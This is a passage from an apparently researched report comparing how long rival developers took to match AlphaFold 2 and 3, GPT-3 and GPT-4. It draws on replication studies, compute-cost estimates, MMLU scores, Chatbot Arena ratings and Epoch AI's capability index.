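Even so, for a month RoseTTAFold was probably the most accurate program that outside scientists could run. The Institute for Protein Design's *RoseTTAFold accurate protein structure prediction accessible to all* (2021) reports that users submitted more than 4,500 proteins to its web server in that time. RoseTTAFold's models also helped solve four crystal structures for which templates from known proteins and models from trRosetta had both failed.

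On 15 July 2021 *Science* published the RoseTTAFold paper and *Nature* published the AlphaFold 2 paper. DeepMind released its code and trained model with the paper (open publication, in the terms used earlier), so anyone who wanted AlphaFold 2's accuracy could now download the system itself. By then, about a year after the predictions and seven and a half months after the announcement, no rival had matched that accuracy.

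### OpenFold and the cost of retraining

*AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* notes that DeepMind did not release AlphaFold 2's training code or full training data. People could run the model, but a group that wanted to change its design or check that the published training method worked had to rebuild the missing code and data.

OpenFold's developers did that rebuild by following the published architecture and writing their own training code. They needed alignments for a vast number of proteins, and producing these takes millions of hours of processor time, according to *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction*. They published the alignments as a database, OpenProteinSet, so that other groups would not have to repeat the work.

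The paper on that database, *OpenProteinSet*, describes a training run on 44 GPUs and a comparison with AlphaFold 2 on 90 domains from the next CASP round, in 2022. OpenFold's mean GDT was 73.8 and AlphaFold 2's was 74.6. The difference is about 1%, within the 2% that Cottier's definition of strict replication allows, and OpenFold did at least as well on exactly half of the targets. (Both scores are far below 92.4 because the proteins were different and the figures are means for a single model, so they say nothing about a decline since 2020.)

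To save money, the OpenFold team used DeepMind's trained model to generate the predicted structures for self-distillation. OpenFold therefore learned partly from AlphaFold 2's outputs, which weakens the claim that it replicated AlphaFold 2 from scratch. It also trained on experimental structures up to December 2021, more than three years later than the April 2018 limit in DeepMind's paper. These differences don't make OpenFold less useful, but a group without access to AlphaFold 2 would have had a harder task.

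Retraining also let researchers study how the model learns, which they could not do with DeepMind's finished model. The OpenFold team examined the model at intermediate training steps, and *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* reports that separate training runs tended to progress similarly, starting with a one-dimensional representation of the structure.

The team posted its paper as a preprint in November 2022, 16 months after DeepMind published the method. The Baker group had come close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy in less than half that time, without the published method to work from. But rebuilding AlphaFold 2 was less urgent once it was free to download, and reproducing a result to within 1% is a stricter goal than building a good program quickly.

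### AlphaFold 3 and its open successors

CASP's main category tested predictions of single proteins, and the organisers named complexes, in which several molecules fit together, as the next challenge. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. It predicts the structures of complexes that proteins form with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The Baker laboratory was already working on the same problem, and the Institute for Protein Design published its own program, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, in *Science* in 2024.

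This time DeepMind published a detailed description of the method but withheld the code, and scientists could use the program only through a website that limited what they could submit. After many of them protested, DeepMind released the code in November 2024 and made the trained model available on request for academic use. AlphaFold 3 is not open-weight in the sense used here, because not everyone can download the model.

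By then others had built similar programs from the description of AlphaFold 3. The American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November, under a licence that allows commercial use. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, produced Protenix, a trainable reimplementation of AlphaFold 3. Boltz-2, released in June 2025, also estimates how strongly a drug molecule binds to its target.

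The table lists these dates with the earlier ones. The last column is as important as the months, because only OpenFold's row records a match supported by a direct comparison on later proteins.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Months | Did the follower match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 makes its last CASP14 predictions, July 2020 | RoseTTAFold enters CAMEO, 15 May 2021 | about 10 | No, but close |
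| CASP announces the result, 30 November 2020 | RoseTTAFold preprint, 15 June 2021 | 6.5 | No, but close |
| AlphaFold 2 paper, 15 July 2021 | OpenFold preprint, November 2022 | about 16 | Yes, within about 1% |
| AlphaFold 3 paper, 8 May 2024 | Chai-1, September 2024 | about 4 | By its developer's account |
| AlphaFold 3 paper, 8 May 2024 | Boltz-1, November 2024 | about 6 | By its developers' account |

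The claims for Chai-1 and Boltz-1 came from their own developers, who tested them on structures that were already public. Developers can try to exclude such structures from the training data, but close relatives of a test protein may remain, and a model can do well by reproducing a similar complex from that data. CASP's 2024 round could not check the claims because it collected predictions over the summer, before either program was available. Four months is therefore the time until a rival first claimed to equal AlphaFold 3, which is a weaker finding than the ten months RoseTTAFold took to come demonstrably close to AlphaFold 2.

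## A documented case study: GPT-3 and the models that matched it

Most of what outsiders know about how quickly rivals matched GPT-3 comes from a 2022 study by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, which drew on papers and conversations with people who had built such models. In 2020, nobody ran a contest for language models like CASP, where assessors could compare protein structure prediction programs on the same unseen problems.

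### What GPT-3 was and why it was hard to repeat

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and it trained on about 300 billion tokens. The approximation given earlier puts the compute at

$$C \approx 6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.15 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

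which is about two orders of magnitude more than GPT-2 needed. At this size GPT-3 could often do a task it had no special training for, such as translating a sentence, after seeing a few examples in the user's request.

OpenAI disclosed much of how it built GPT-3. In January 2020 it published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which showed that a model's prediction error falls predictably as the model, its data and its compute grow. The GPT-3 paper described the architecture and the training settings. OpenAI withheld the trained model and the training code, and let customers use GPT-3 through an API.

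Rivals therefore knew roughly what to build, but the model's size made it difficult. At two bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes. The NVIDIA V100 GPUs OpenAI used hold 32 gigabytes each, so storing the model takes at least 11 of them, and training needs much more memory. Engineers have to split the examples, the layers, and even the arithmetic within a layer among many chips, then keep those chips synchronized for weeks. A researcher who trains large models told Cottier that a team needs enough compute for several attempts, because the first one will probably fail.

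### How Cottier studied it

Cottier spent about 500 hours on the research and consulted around 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He examined nine models in depth, including GPT-3, and surveyed others up to September 2022. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it learned by predicting text and used at least $10^{23}$ FLOP. In *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, he concedes that compute is a flawed proxy for ability, since a developer can waste it. Seven of the nine models meet this definition. He included the other two, PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B, because the attempts were informative.

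Cottier gives 90% intervals for most of his figures, meaning he thinks each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Where he had no systematic way to calculate an interval, he chose a range he would be willing to bet on, so these intervals mostly express his judgment. He is about 80% confident in his rankings of each model against GPT-3. His data are public, but he labels the database a work in progress, warns that most cells will stay empty, and says its sources are not always the most reliable available.

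### Seven months and twenty-three months

Both of Cottier's intervals start with the GPT-3 paper. The seven-month interval ends in December 2020, when DeepMind finished training Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained with about $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. DeepMind reported that Gopher beat the previous best result on 100 tasks, or 81% of those it compared, and the comparison included GPT-3. Cottier is 90% confident that Gopher was the first language model to outperform GPT-3. DeepMind did not disclose Gopher until December 2021 and did not release it.

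The 23-month interval ends in May 2022, when Meta's AI laboratory published OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3 with the same number of parameters. Researchers could apply to download it. Cottier thought it was barely close enough to GPT-3 to count as a strict replication, and he knew of no earlier successful attempt.

The two intervals differ more because of what the laboratories wanted than because of how quickly they could work. DeepMind also had a head start. Geoffrey Irving, the last author on the Gopher paper, told Cottier that work on larger language models began soon after he joined DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019. GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", he said. Cottier considers Gopher an unusually fast response and doubts that it generalises.

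Cottier estimates that Meta's OPT project took 78 days from start to trained model, including 33 days for the final training. Training finished in January 2022, so the project must have begun in October or November 2021, about 17 months after the GPT-3 paper. Most of the 23-month gap therefore passed before Meta started. Meta published OPT four months after training ended.

The table gives other dates between GPT-3 and the end of Cottier's survey. The quality judgments are the ones he made in 2022, before he changed his mind about two of them.

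| Model | Developer | Training finished | Announced | Compared with GPT-3 | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | better | none |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | about May 2021 | May 2021 | as good, with 50% confidence | none |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | about June 2021 | August 2021 | similar | none, API only |
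| PaLM | Google | about November 2021 | April 2022 | better | none |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | January 2022 | February 2022 | worse | anyone |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | similar | on application |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | July 2022 | similar | anyone |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI | by August 2022 | August 2022 | probably better | on application |

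The first publicly known model that plausibly matched GPT-3 was HyperCLOVA, which came 12 months later. Naver trained it mainly for Korean and released little information about it beyond a press release. Its 204 billion parameters show that Naver could build a model of that size, but not how good the model was. *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town*, a Last Week in AI newsletter article about the large models of 2021, notes that a model bigger than GPT-3 is not necessarily better. For example, PanGu-α, which the Chinese company Huawei built with academic and state partners, has slightly more than 200 billion parameters but trained on only about 40 billion tokens. Cottier is 90% confident that it is clearly weaker than GPT-3.

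### Three open models

EleutherAI is a group of volunteers who set out to replicate GPT-3 and publish the result. They came closest with GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters and used about $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's compute. CoreWeave, a cloud startup, lent the group its GPUs for free to test them on a demanding job. Sid Black, who did most of the work, thought there was a 40–50% chance that the group had the skill to match GPT-3 and lacked only the compute. Cottier suspects that this is too optimistic because the group never faced the problems that arise at full scale, but he puts the chance above 20%.

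BLOOM came from BigScience, an open collaboration that the company Hugging Face started with French state agencies. The agencies provided time on a public supercomputer, worth roughly $3.4 million by Cottier's estimate. Anyone could download BLOOM, unlike OPT-175B. If it matched GPT-3, it was therefore the first openly available model to do so, 26 months after the GPT-3 paper.

The developers of GLM-130B, an English and Chinese model, announced that its weights were public, but in October 2022 people still had to fill in an application form to get them. The developers reported better accuracy than GPT-3 on three tests, by about one, four and nine percentage points. They chose which tests to highlight, and Cottier spent only about two hours on this model, so his judgment that it was "probably better" than GPT-3 is tentative.

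On 15 November 2022, more than 29 months after GPT-3, he was 90% confident that nobody had yet published a model that was both clearly better than GPT-3 and free for anyone to download. So researchers waited 23 months for OPT-175B, a model they thought comparable, and an indisputable open match took longer.

### What GPT-3 and its copy cost

The cost estimates below are from Rethink Priorities and cover only compute. The core teams include the people who trained each model and tested its performance.

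| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The final run became about seven times cheaper in two years. Meta used NVIDIA's A100 GPUs, which can do 312 trillion operations a second against 125 trillion for the V100, and which rented for a similar price when Cottier checked. Meta also reported keeping its chips busier, at 47% of their top speed compared with 21% for GPT-3. Multiplying the two improvements gives

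$$\frac{312}{125} \times \frac{47}{21} \approx 5.6$$

which accounts for most of the saving. Cottier cautions that developers may not all measure the utilisation of their chips in the same way.

A follower's bill also depends on its experience. Cottier models the total compute budget $B$ as

$$B = \frac{K D}{U} \times Q\,c$$

where $Q$ is the compute of the final run and $c$ is the rental price of one operation when the chip runs at full speed. $U$ is the fraction of full speed that the team achieves, $D$ is the fraction of the rental price it pays, and $K$ is its total compute divided by the compute of the final run. For GPT-3's $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP on rented A100s, $Qc$ is about $0.82 million. A leading laboratory might own its chips ($D = 0.3$), run them at half speed ($U = 0.5$) and spend as much on preparation as on the final run ($K = 2$). Its budget would be about $1 million.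 A less practised team that rents its chips at a discount ($D = 0.63$), gets 30% of full speed and needs five times the compute of the final run would pay about $8.6 million.

Cottier concluded that only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 on about $2 million ($0.5–5 million). With $10 million ($3–30 million), he thought four people with two years of relevant experience between them could do it. He was 70% confident that these conclusions were roughly right. They may explain why the volunteers, who had some of the experience but far less money, could not finish replicating GPT-3.

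By the end of 2022 matching GPT-3 no longer required a copy of GPT-3. DeepMind's Chinchilla research, published in March 2022, estimated a language model's error $L$ from its parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The Chinchilla scaling law predicts an error of about 2.00 for a model with GPT-3's parameter count and training data. A model with 15 billion parameters would reach the same error if trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, which would take $1.05 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute. Cottier estimates that the final training run would cost $0.29 million on a developer's own hardware and $0.96 million on rented chips. He notes that equal error does not guarantee equal scores on particular tasks. Meta had already finished training OPT-175B when the scaling law was published, so only DeepMind could have used it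 by May 2022.

### What held rivals back and what helped them

Cottier ranks access to compute as the biggest obstacle. He estimates that compute cost a typical project 16 times as much as salaries (range 3 to 81), and 31 times as much as collecting GPT-3's raw training text would have. The next biggest obstacle was expertise, especially in running training across many chips. Salary costs understate this obstacle, because a group that cannot hire such experts is stuck regardless of what they would have been paid. He was 85% confident that no university, independent group, very small company or state laboratory had publicly produced a comparable model on its own in the two years after GPT-3.

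This ranking doesn't apply to the richest laboratories. Google had the chips and the engineers, but it took an estimated 18 months to train PaLM, which surpassed GPT-3. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that laboratories like Google clearly had the resources even before OpenAI did, but she was unsure whether building such a model would have been a priority. Cottier believes Google and DeepMind mainly lacked the insight that a much larger model would be so useful.

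That is why publicity comes first in his list of what sped rivals up. Interest surged more after API users posted examples of GPT-3's abilities on Twitter than when the paper came out. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought DeepMind's and Google's work forward by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. Free compute from sponsors comes second, and made GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM possible.

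Open-source software for large training runs comes third. Meta and AI21 Labs used NVIDIA's Megatron-LM code, as did EleutherAI and BigScience, so companies with plenty of engineers benefited from it too. Cottier thinks the lack of published training code delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by two months but OPT-175B by only two weeks.

### The publication delays

A senior member of OpenAI told the researcher Toby Shevlane that "GPT-3 existed for a long time before the paper came out." Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI could have published four months earlier, and DeepMind nine months earlier, if each had written up its work as soon as training ended. Both companies seem to have delayed partly because they wanted to keep a powerful model from spreading before people understood its risks.

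The seven months between OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3 and DeepMind's completion of Gopher show how fast DeepMind reacted, but OpenAI's lead was longer because it had delayed publication. If OpenAI could have published in late January 2020, it had finished training GPT-3 by then, at least ten months before DeepMind finished Gopher in December. The two papers appeared about 18 months apart, and the gap would have been about 13 months if neither laboratory had delayed. The ten- and 13-month figures depend on Cottier's rough estimates of the delays, but the estimates do not have to be exact to show that OpenAI's lead was longer than seven months.

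### Weaknesses of the study

Some of Cottier's numbers have little evidence behind them. To judge how early GPT-3 arrived, he combined three estimates of when the field would otherwise have produced it: 25 months after May 2020 from the general trend in training compute, two months from an adjusted version of the trend, and 12 months from a remark by one researcher. He weighted these 30%, 50% and 20%, which gives 11 months. Different weights could have given almost any answer from two months to two years. He also says in one place that EleutherAI saved one month by copying GPT-3's published settings, and in another that it saved two weeks.

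Someone may have matched GPT-3 without announcing it. One person responding to the study guessed that Anthropic, a company founded by people who had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, privately reached the same level in mid-2021. Cottier thinks secret work by intelligence agencies is plausible, but he knows of none. He also considered whether another laboratory had a similar model nearly ready in May 2020 and held it back to avoid looking second. He put the probability of this below 50%, because he would expect such a laboratory to have published something better within six months, and nobody did. If there was an unannounced match before December 2020, the true gap was shorter than seven months, but no one outside the laboratories could tell.

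Only two groups, EleutherAI and Meta, openly set out to replicate GPT-3 at full strength. The nine comparable models that came before OPT-175B were meant to be larger, to work in another language or to use a different training method. Their developers might have replicated GPT-3 earlier if they had wanted to. One success in two attempts is too little evidence to show how long replication normally takes.

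GPT-3 may also be an unusual landmark. Readers pointed out that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 had capable rivals much sooner than GPT-3 did, including the open model Stable Diffusion. Cottier replied that Stable Diffusion needed about a sixth of GPT-3's compute and ran on better chips, which by his rough calculation made it 36 times cheaper to train. His language-model results may therefore apply more to expensive models than to AI in general. He guessed that his broader probabilities would move by 20 percentage points on average if these results did not generalise.

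### Was OPT-175B as good as GPT-3?

Meta described OPT-175B as "comparable" to GPT-3. On the 14 benchmarks with scores for both models, OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate on average, which just meets the threshold for strict replication. Cottier had based that threshold partly on Meta's description, so the test was bound to be lenient towards OPT-175B.

People who used both models soon disagreed with Meta. Several of Cottier's readers reported that practitioners found OPT-175B much worse than GPT-3 in practice, whatever its benchmark scores, and one had heard that even the far smaller GPT-NeoX was better. These were impressions, not controlled tests. OpenAI had also kept improving the GPT-3 it offered through the API, so people comparing the two in late 2022 may have been comparing OPT-175B with a better model than the 2020 original. Cottier concluded that Meta's main comparisons used the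 original GPT-3's published scores, but we can't tell from this which version the disappointed users had in mind.

He accepted the criticism anyway. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM very likely had significantly worse overall ability than GPT-3. He told a reader that if he were starting again he would probably not class OPT-175B as a successful replication. The original figure stayed in the report.

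If he was right to change his mind, the 23-month interval does not end with a model that matched GPT-3. The seven-month interval for Gopher still holds, but the one for a strict replication becomes more than two and a half years, with no known end date when the study closed. By then, developers had less reason to attempt a strict replication, because Chinchilla had shown how to reach the same level with a much smaller model.

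### What happened to the forecast of secrecy

In late 2022 Cottier was 70% confident that the developers he named as the top three (OpenAI, Google and DeepMind) would publish less on average than they had in the previous three years. He expected them to hold back to protect their lead and commercial secrets, to avoid drawing regulators' attention, and out of concern about misuse. Until then, the developers in all his case studies had published the main details of their models' architecture and training.

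The forecast soon came true. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, omitted the number of parameters, the training compute and what the training data contained. Google, which merged DeepMind with its own AI laboratory that April, has not disclosed the size of its main Gemini models either. Both companies have since released downloadable models but kept their strongest ones closed.

Cottier also expected some developers to keep publishing models in reaction to this secrecy. He was 70% confident that for the next five years at least one of them would stay within a year of the best models and deliberately share its own. Epoch AI's estimates, which put open-weight models three to seven months behind, are consistent with that so far. His study is harder to repeat for newer models. He could compare compute, training data and team sizes because developers had reported them in their papers,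 but for GPT-4 an outsider has to start with the release date and the scores.

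## Release dates and rankings: how long rivals took to reach GPT-4's level

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and published almost nothing about how it had built the model. Outsiders therefore could not repeat Cottier's GPT-3 analysis for GPT-4, so the evidence on who caught up consists of release dates, test scores and rankings.

GPT-4 had a wide lead in OpenAI's own tests. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives its score as 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. The best language model from any other developer scored 70.7% under similar conditions, and a model that its developer had tuned for such tests scored 75.2%. On a set of short programming tasks, GPT-4 solved 67% and the best outside language model solved 26%. GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5, the model behind the first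 version of ChatGPT, scored in the bottom 10%.

GPT-4's lead was uneven. On a test of working out whom a pronoun refers to, it beat Google's best model by only 87.5% to 85.1%, and on a reading comprehension test a specialised system still scored higher. GPT-4 solved 3 of 45 hard problems from a programming practice site and ranked below 95% of human entrants in coding contests. Its 92% on school mathematics, against 58.8% for the best rival, is also weaker evidence of a lead, because OpenAI had included part of that benchmark's practice set in the training data.

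The report describes GPT-4 as a Transformer (the architecture nearly all language models use) that OpenAI trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted with reinforcement learning based on human ratings of its answers. OpenAI withheld the rest, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It did disclose that it had predicted GPT-4's final error before training ended, from much smaller models, by fitting a curve of the form

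$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

where $C$ is the training compute and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. Rivals could learn from this that a very large training run need not be a gamble, but not how large OpenAI's had been. Epoch AI estimates it at $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about 67 times GPT-3's compute, and rates the estimate as "likely".

### The claimed matches

Most developers who claimed to have caught up quoted MMLU, so the table gives that score where one exists. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The last column gives the ECI, on which the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 125.8. The table counts months from 14 March 2023 to each model's announcement.

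| Model | Announced | Months | Test and score | Who ran the test | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.0 (Baidu, closed) | 17 October 2023 | 7.1 | stage demonstration, no score | Baidu | none |
| Gemini Ultra (Google, closed) | 6 December 2023 | 8.8 | MMLU, 90.0% or 83.7% | Google | none |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu AI, closed) | 16 January 2024 | 10.1 | MMLU, 81.5% | Zhipu AI | none |
| Mistral Large (Mistral AI, closed) | 26 February 2024 | 11.5 | MMLU, 81.2% | Mistral AI | 120.9 |
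| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic, closed) | 4 March 2024 | 11.7 | MMLU, 86.8% | Anthropic | 126.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, open) | 23 July 2024 | 16.3 | MMLU, 87.3% | Meta | 129.0 |
| Yi-Lightning (01.AI, closed) | 18 October 2024 | 19.2 | Chatbot Arena, just above GPT-4o | public votes | none |
| DeepSeek V3 (DeepSeek, open) | 26 December 2024 | 21.5 | MMLU, 88.5% | DeepSeek | 133.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Max (Alibaba, closed) | 28 January 2025 | 22.5 | ECI only | Epoch AI | 133.4 |

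Gemini Ultra has two scores because Google tested it in two ways. In the usual method, the model sees five solved examples and then answers. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% this way, below GPT-4's 86.4%. In Google's other method, the model worked through each question 32 times and gave its most common answer, if enough of the attempts agreed. Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% this way, and Google's technical report gave GPT-4's score as 87.3%. Google's announcement, however, compared Gemini Ultra's 90.0% with GPT-4's 86.4% from the five-example method. Customers could not use Gemini Ultra until 8 February 2024, two months after the announcement.

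Claude 3 Opus had an even smaller lead over GPT-4 on MMLU, 0.4 points, but its developer used the same method for both models on that test, and the lead on programming tasks was large (84.9% to 67.0%). Claude 3 Opus also clearly improved on GPT-4 in WeirdML, the independent test in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which measures how well models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Claude 3 Opus is therefore the safest choice for the first model to match GPT-4, just under twelve months after GPT-4's release.

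Mistral Large did not match GPT-4. Its MMLU score was five points lower, and Mistral described it as second only to GPT-4 among models available through an API.

The earliest claim came from Robin Li, chief executive of the Chinese company Baidu, who said in October 2023 that Ernie 4.0 was in no way inferior to GPT-4. Baidu supported this with demonstrations on stage rather than benchmark scores, so the claim does not count as a match under the definition used here. Three months later, Zhipu AI made the more modest claim that GLM-4 was approaching GPT-4. It gave a specific figure that others could dispute, a score of 81.5%, which is about 94% of GPT-4's.

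By the middle of 2024, Chinese developers had better evidence of matching GPT-4. Their strongest early result was Alibaba's open model Qwen2-72B, which reached an ECI of 125.4 on 7 June 2024, just below GPT-4's score and nearly 15 months after GPT-4's release. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Qwen2-72B's delay was therefore about as long as the longest gap in that range.

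### What a Chatbot Arena rating measures

Yi-Lightning's entry in the table depends on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in May 2023. Visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models, and pick the better answer or declare a tie. The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

The site turns the votes into ratings on the same kind of Elo scale that Silver and colleagues used for AlphaGo. The difference between two ratings predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other:

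$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A's rating is 100 points higher than B's, A should win 64% of the votes between them. At first the operators updated ratings after every vote, starting each model at 1,000 and raising its rating more if it beat a stronger opponent. The ratings then depended on the order of the votes, which makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes, but not for a model that stays the same. In December 2023 the operators switched to the Bradley–Terry method, which uses the same formula but finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once.

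A vote of this kind also appears in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. OpenAI collected 5,214 prompts from users and asked people to choose between answers without knowing which model had written them. They preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 on 70.2% of the prompts. Putting that into the formula gives

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{0.702}{0.298} \approx 149$$

or a lead of about 150 points. GPT-4's lead over rivals on Chatbot Arena shrank over the following year. In late January 2024 Google's chatbot Bard, running a version of Gemini Pro, passed the original GPT-4 and took second place behind GPT-4 Turbo, the updated version that OpenAI had released in November. Bard could search the web and GPT-4 in the Arena could not, so it was not a clean comparison. In late March Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 Turbo as well, by 1,253 points to 1,251.

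Claude 3 Opus's two-point lead in March meant winning 50.3% of votes, which is practically a tie. OpenAI released another version of GPT-4 Turbo in April and was back in first place within days. By the Arena's rankings, a rival matched GPT-4 either in January with Bard (after 10.5 months) or in March with Claude 3 Opus (after a little over twelve). The dates differ mostly because Claude 3 Opus had to beat a better version of GPT-4.

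Since visitors write their own questions, a developer cannot train a model on the answers in advance, but it can train a model to be liked. Visitors often ask easy questions that many models answer well, and they seldom check whether an answer is true. They tend to prefer longer answers with headings and lists, and they mark down models that refuse to reply. In August 2024 the operators adjusted the calculation to estimate how models would rank without the advantage of length and formatting. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B both moved up, so the standard ranking had underrated two of the models that matter most for dating a GPT-4 match.

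A clearer example came in April 2025, when Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation. That version took second place, while the one Meta released for download ranked about thirty places lower. An Arena rating can therefore show that people liked a particular version of a model at a particular time, but voters mostly weren't judging whether it could do as much as GPT-4 on difficult work.

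### GPT-4's year at the top

The ECI depends less on taste. Epoch AI computes it from more than 50 benchmarks, and it covers 168 models released since January 2023. It isn't wholly independent of developers, because it combines Epoch AI's own tests with scores that developers and benchmark makers report.

In July 2026 Epoch AI published an analysis by Jaeho Lee of how long each model had held the highest ECI. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it. Epoch AI dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February 2024, as in its version name, but Anthropic announced it on 4 March, which would make GPT-4's lead four days longer. From Claude 3 Opus through June 2026, seventeen models took the lead, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks.

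A model can lose first place to another model from its own developer, so the table does not show that the time rivals take to catch up has fallen from a year to seven weeks. The day counts are from Epoch AI, and the third column comes from the release dates and scores in the same data.

| Leader | Days at the top | Overtaken by | Same developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 352 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | no |
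| o1 (OpenAI) | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | no |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 96 | o1 (OpenAI) | yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 84 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | no |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 61 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | yes |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | 58 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | yes |

OpenAI's models held five of these six leads, and three of the five ended when OpenAI released something better. GPT-5 spent 61 days at the top, but the first rival to score higher was apparently Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, 103 days after GPT-5's release. If a company released a slightly better model every month while its rivals stayed a year behind, the median time at the top would be one month, but the catch-up interval would be twelve months.

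How long a model leads also depends on how far it beats the previous leader. A half-point lead is easy to pass, and Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, even one smaller than the margin of error. It estimates that counting only statistically significant changes would lengthen several leads moderately. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 narrowly, scoring 126.9 to 125.8, and their uncertainty ranges (124.5 to 131.9 and 121.4 to 133.4) overlap almost completely.

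Even GPT-4's 352 days at the top depend partly on a missing score. Epoch AI's table lists the GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023 but has no ECI score for it. Chatbot Arena voters preferred it to the original GPT-4, and if it had also scored higher on the index, the original's time at the top would have ended after 237 days. A rival would still have taken 352 days to pass the original. GPT-4's time at the top equals the time a rival took to pass it only because no other scored OpenAI model came between it and Claude 3 Opus.

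The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that the chart can show either how long rivals needed to match an exceptional model or how much competition has increased since. The first reading is sound for GPT-4. The second is right about how quickly new models appear, but leaders can replace one another faster without any rival closing the gap.

### How long open models took

Ben Cottier led a study of open models that Epoch AI published in November 2024. TIME quoted his summary of the main finding, that the best open model was on a par with closed ones, "but with a lag of about one year". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

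The team compared hundreds of notable models released since 2018 on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and on training compute, which has usually been a good guide to a model's ability. Compute does not depend on the choice of test, but it misses improvements in efficiency, which let some open models do as well as closed ones with less compute. Both measures date the first open model to match GPT-4 to the release of Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1 405B used about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and no earlier open model in its database comes near GPT-4's $2.1 \times 10^{25}$.

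Other tests show a roughly similar gap. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that Llama 3.1 405B took more than a year to equal GPT-4 on WeirdML. That comparison uses the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the interval is 13 months rather than 16.

Estimates for DeepSeek V3 agree less, because the interval depends heavily on the index used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and matches each record-setting open model with the earliest closed model at the same level. It matches DeepSeek V3 with Claude 3 Opus, released 9.8 months earlier, the widest gap in the paper's series. Cloutier and colleagues averaged four benchmarks, with the best score of the period set to 100, and put DeepSeek V3 at 94.1 and GPT-4o at 95.5. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model from May 2024, was newer than Claude 3 Opus, so the gap by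 this measure was only about seven months. On the ECI, DeepSeek V3 is six points above Claude 3 Opus and four above GPT-4o. All three measures place DeepSeek V3 at or above the level of the original GPT-4, but they don't establish how far behind the leading models it was.

Llama 3.1 405B scored only 86 in their composite, well short of GPT-4o, although the two are level on the ECI. TIME suggested that the gap could shrink further if Meta released its next model, Llama 4, openly. Meta released it in April 2025, but the larger version, Maverick, had an ECI of 133.0, no better than DeepSeek V3 had reached in December. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144.9 a few days earlier. Open models kept catching up with closed ones, with a lag that Epoch AI later estimated at a few months, but most of this progress came from Chinese developers rather than Meta.

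### Which GPT-4?

OpenAI kept the name GPT-4 through several models, and a rival's date of arrival depends on which of them it had to equal. Llama 3.1 405B has an ECI of 129.0, above all the versions here:

| OpenAI's version | Released | ECI | Months until Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4, first update | 13 June 2023 | 121.7 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, third release | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 3.4 |
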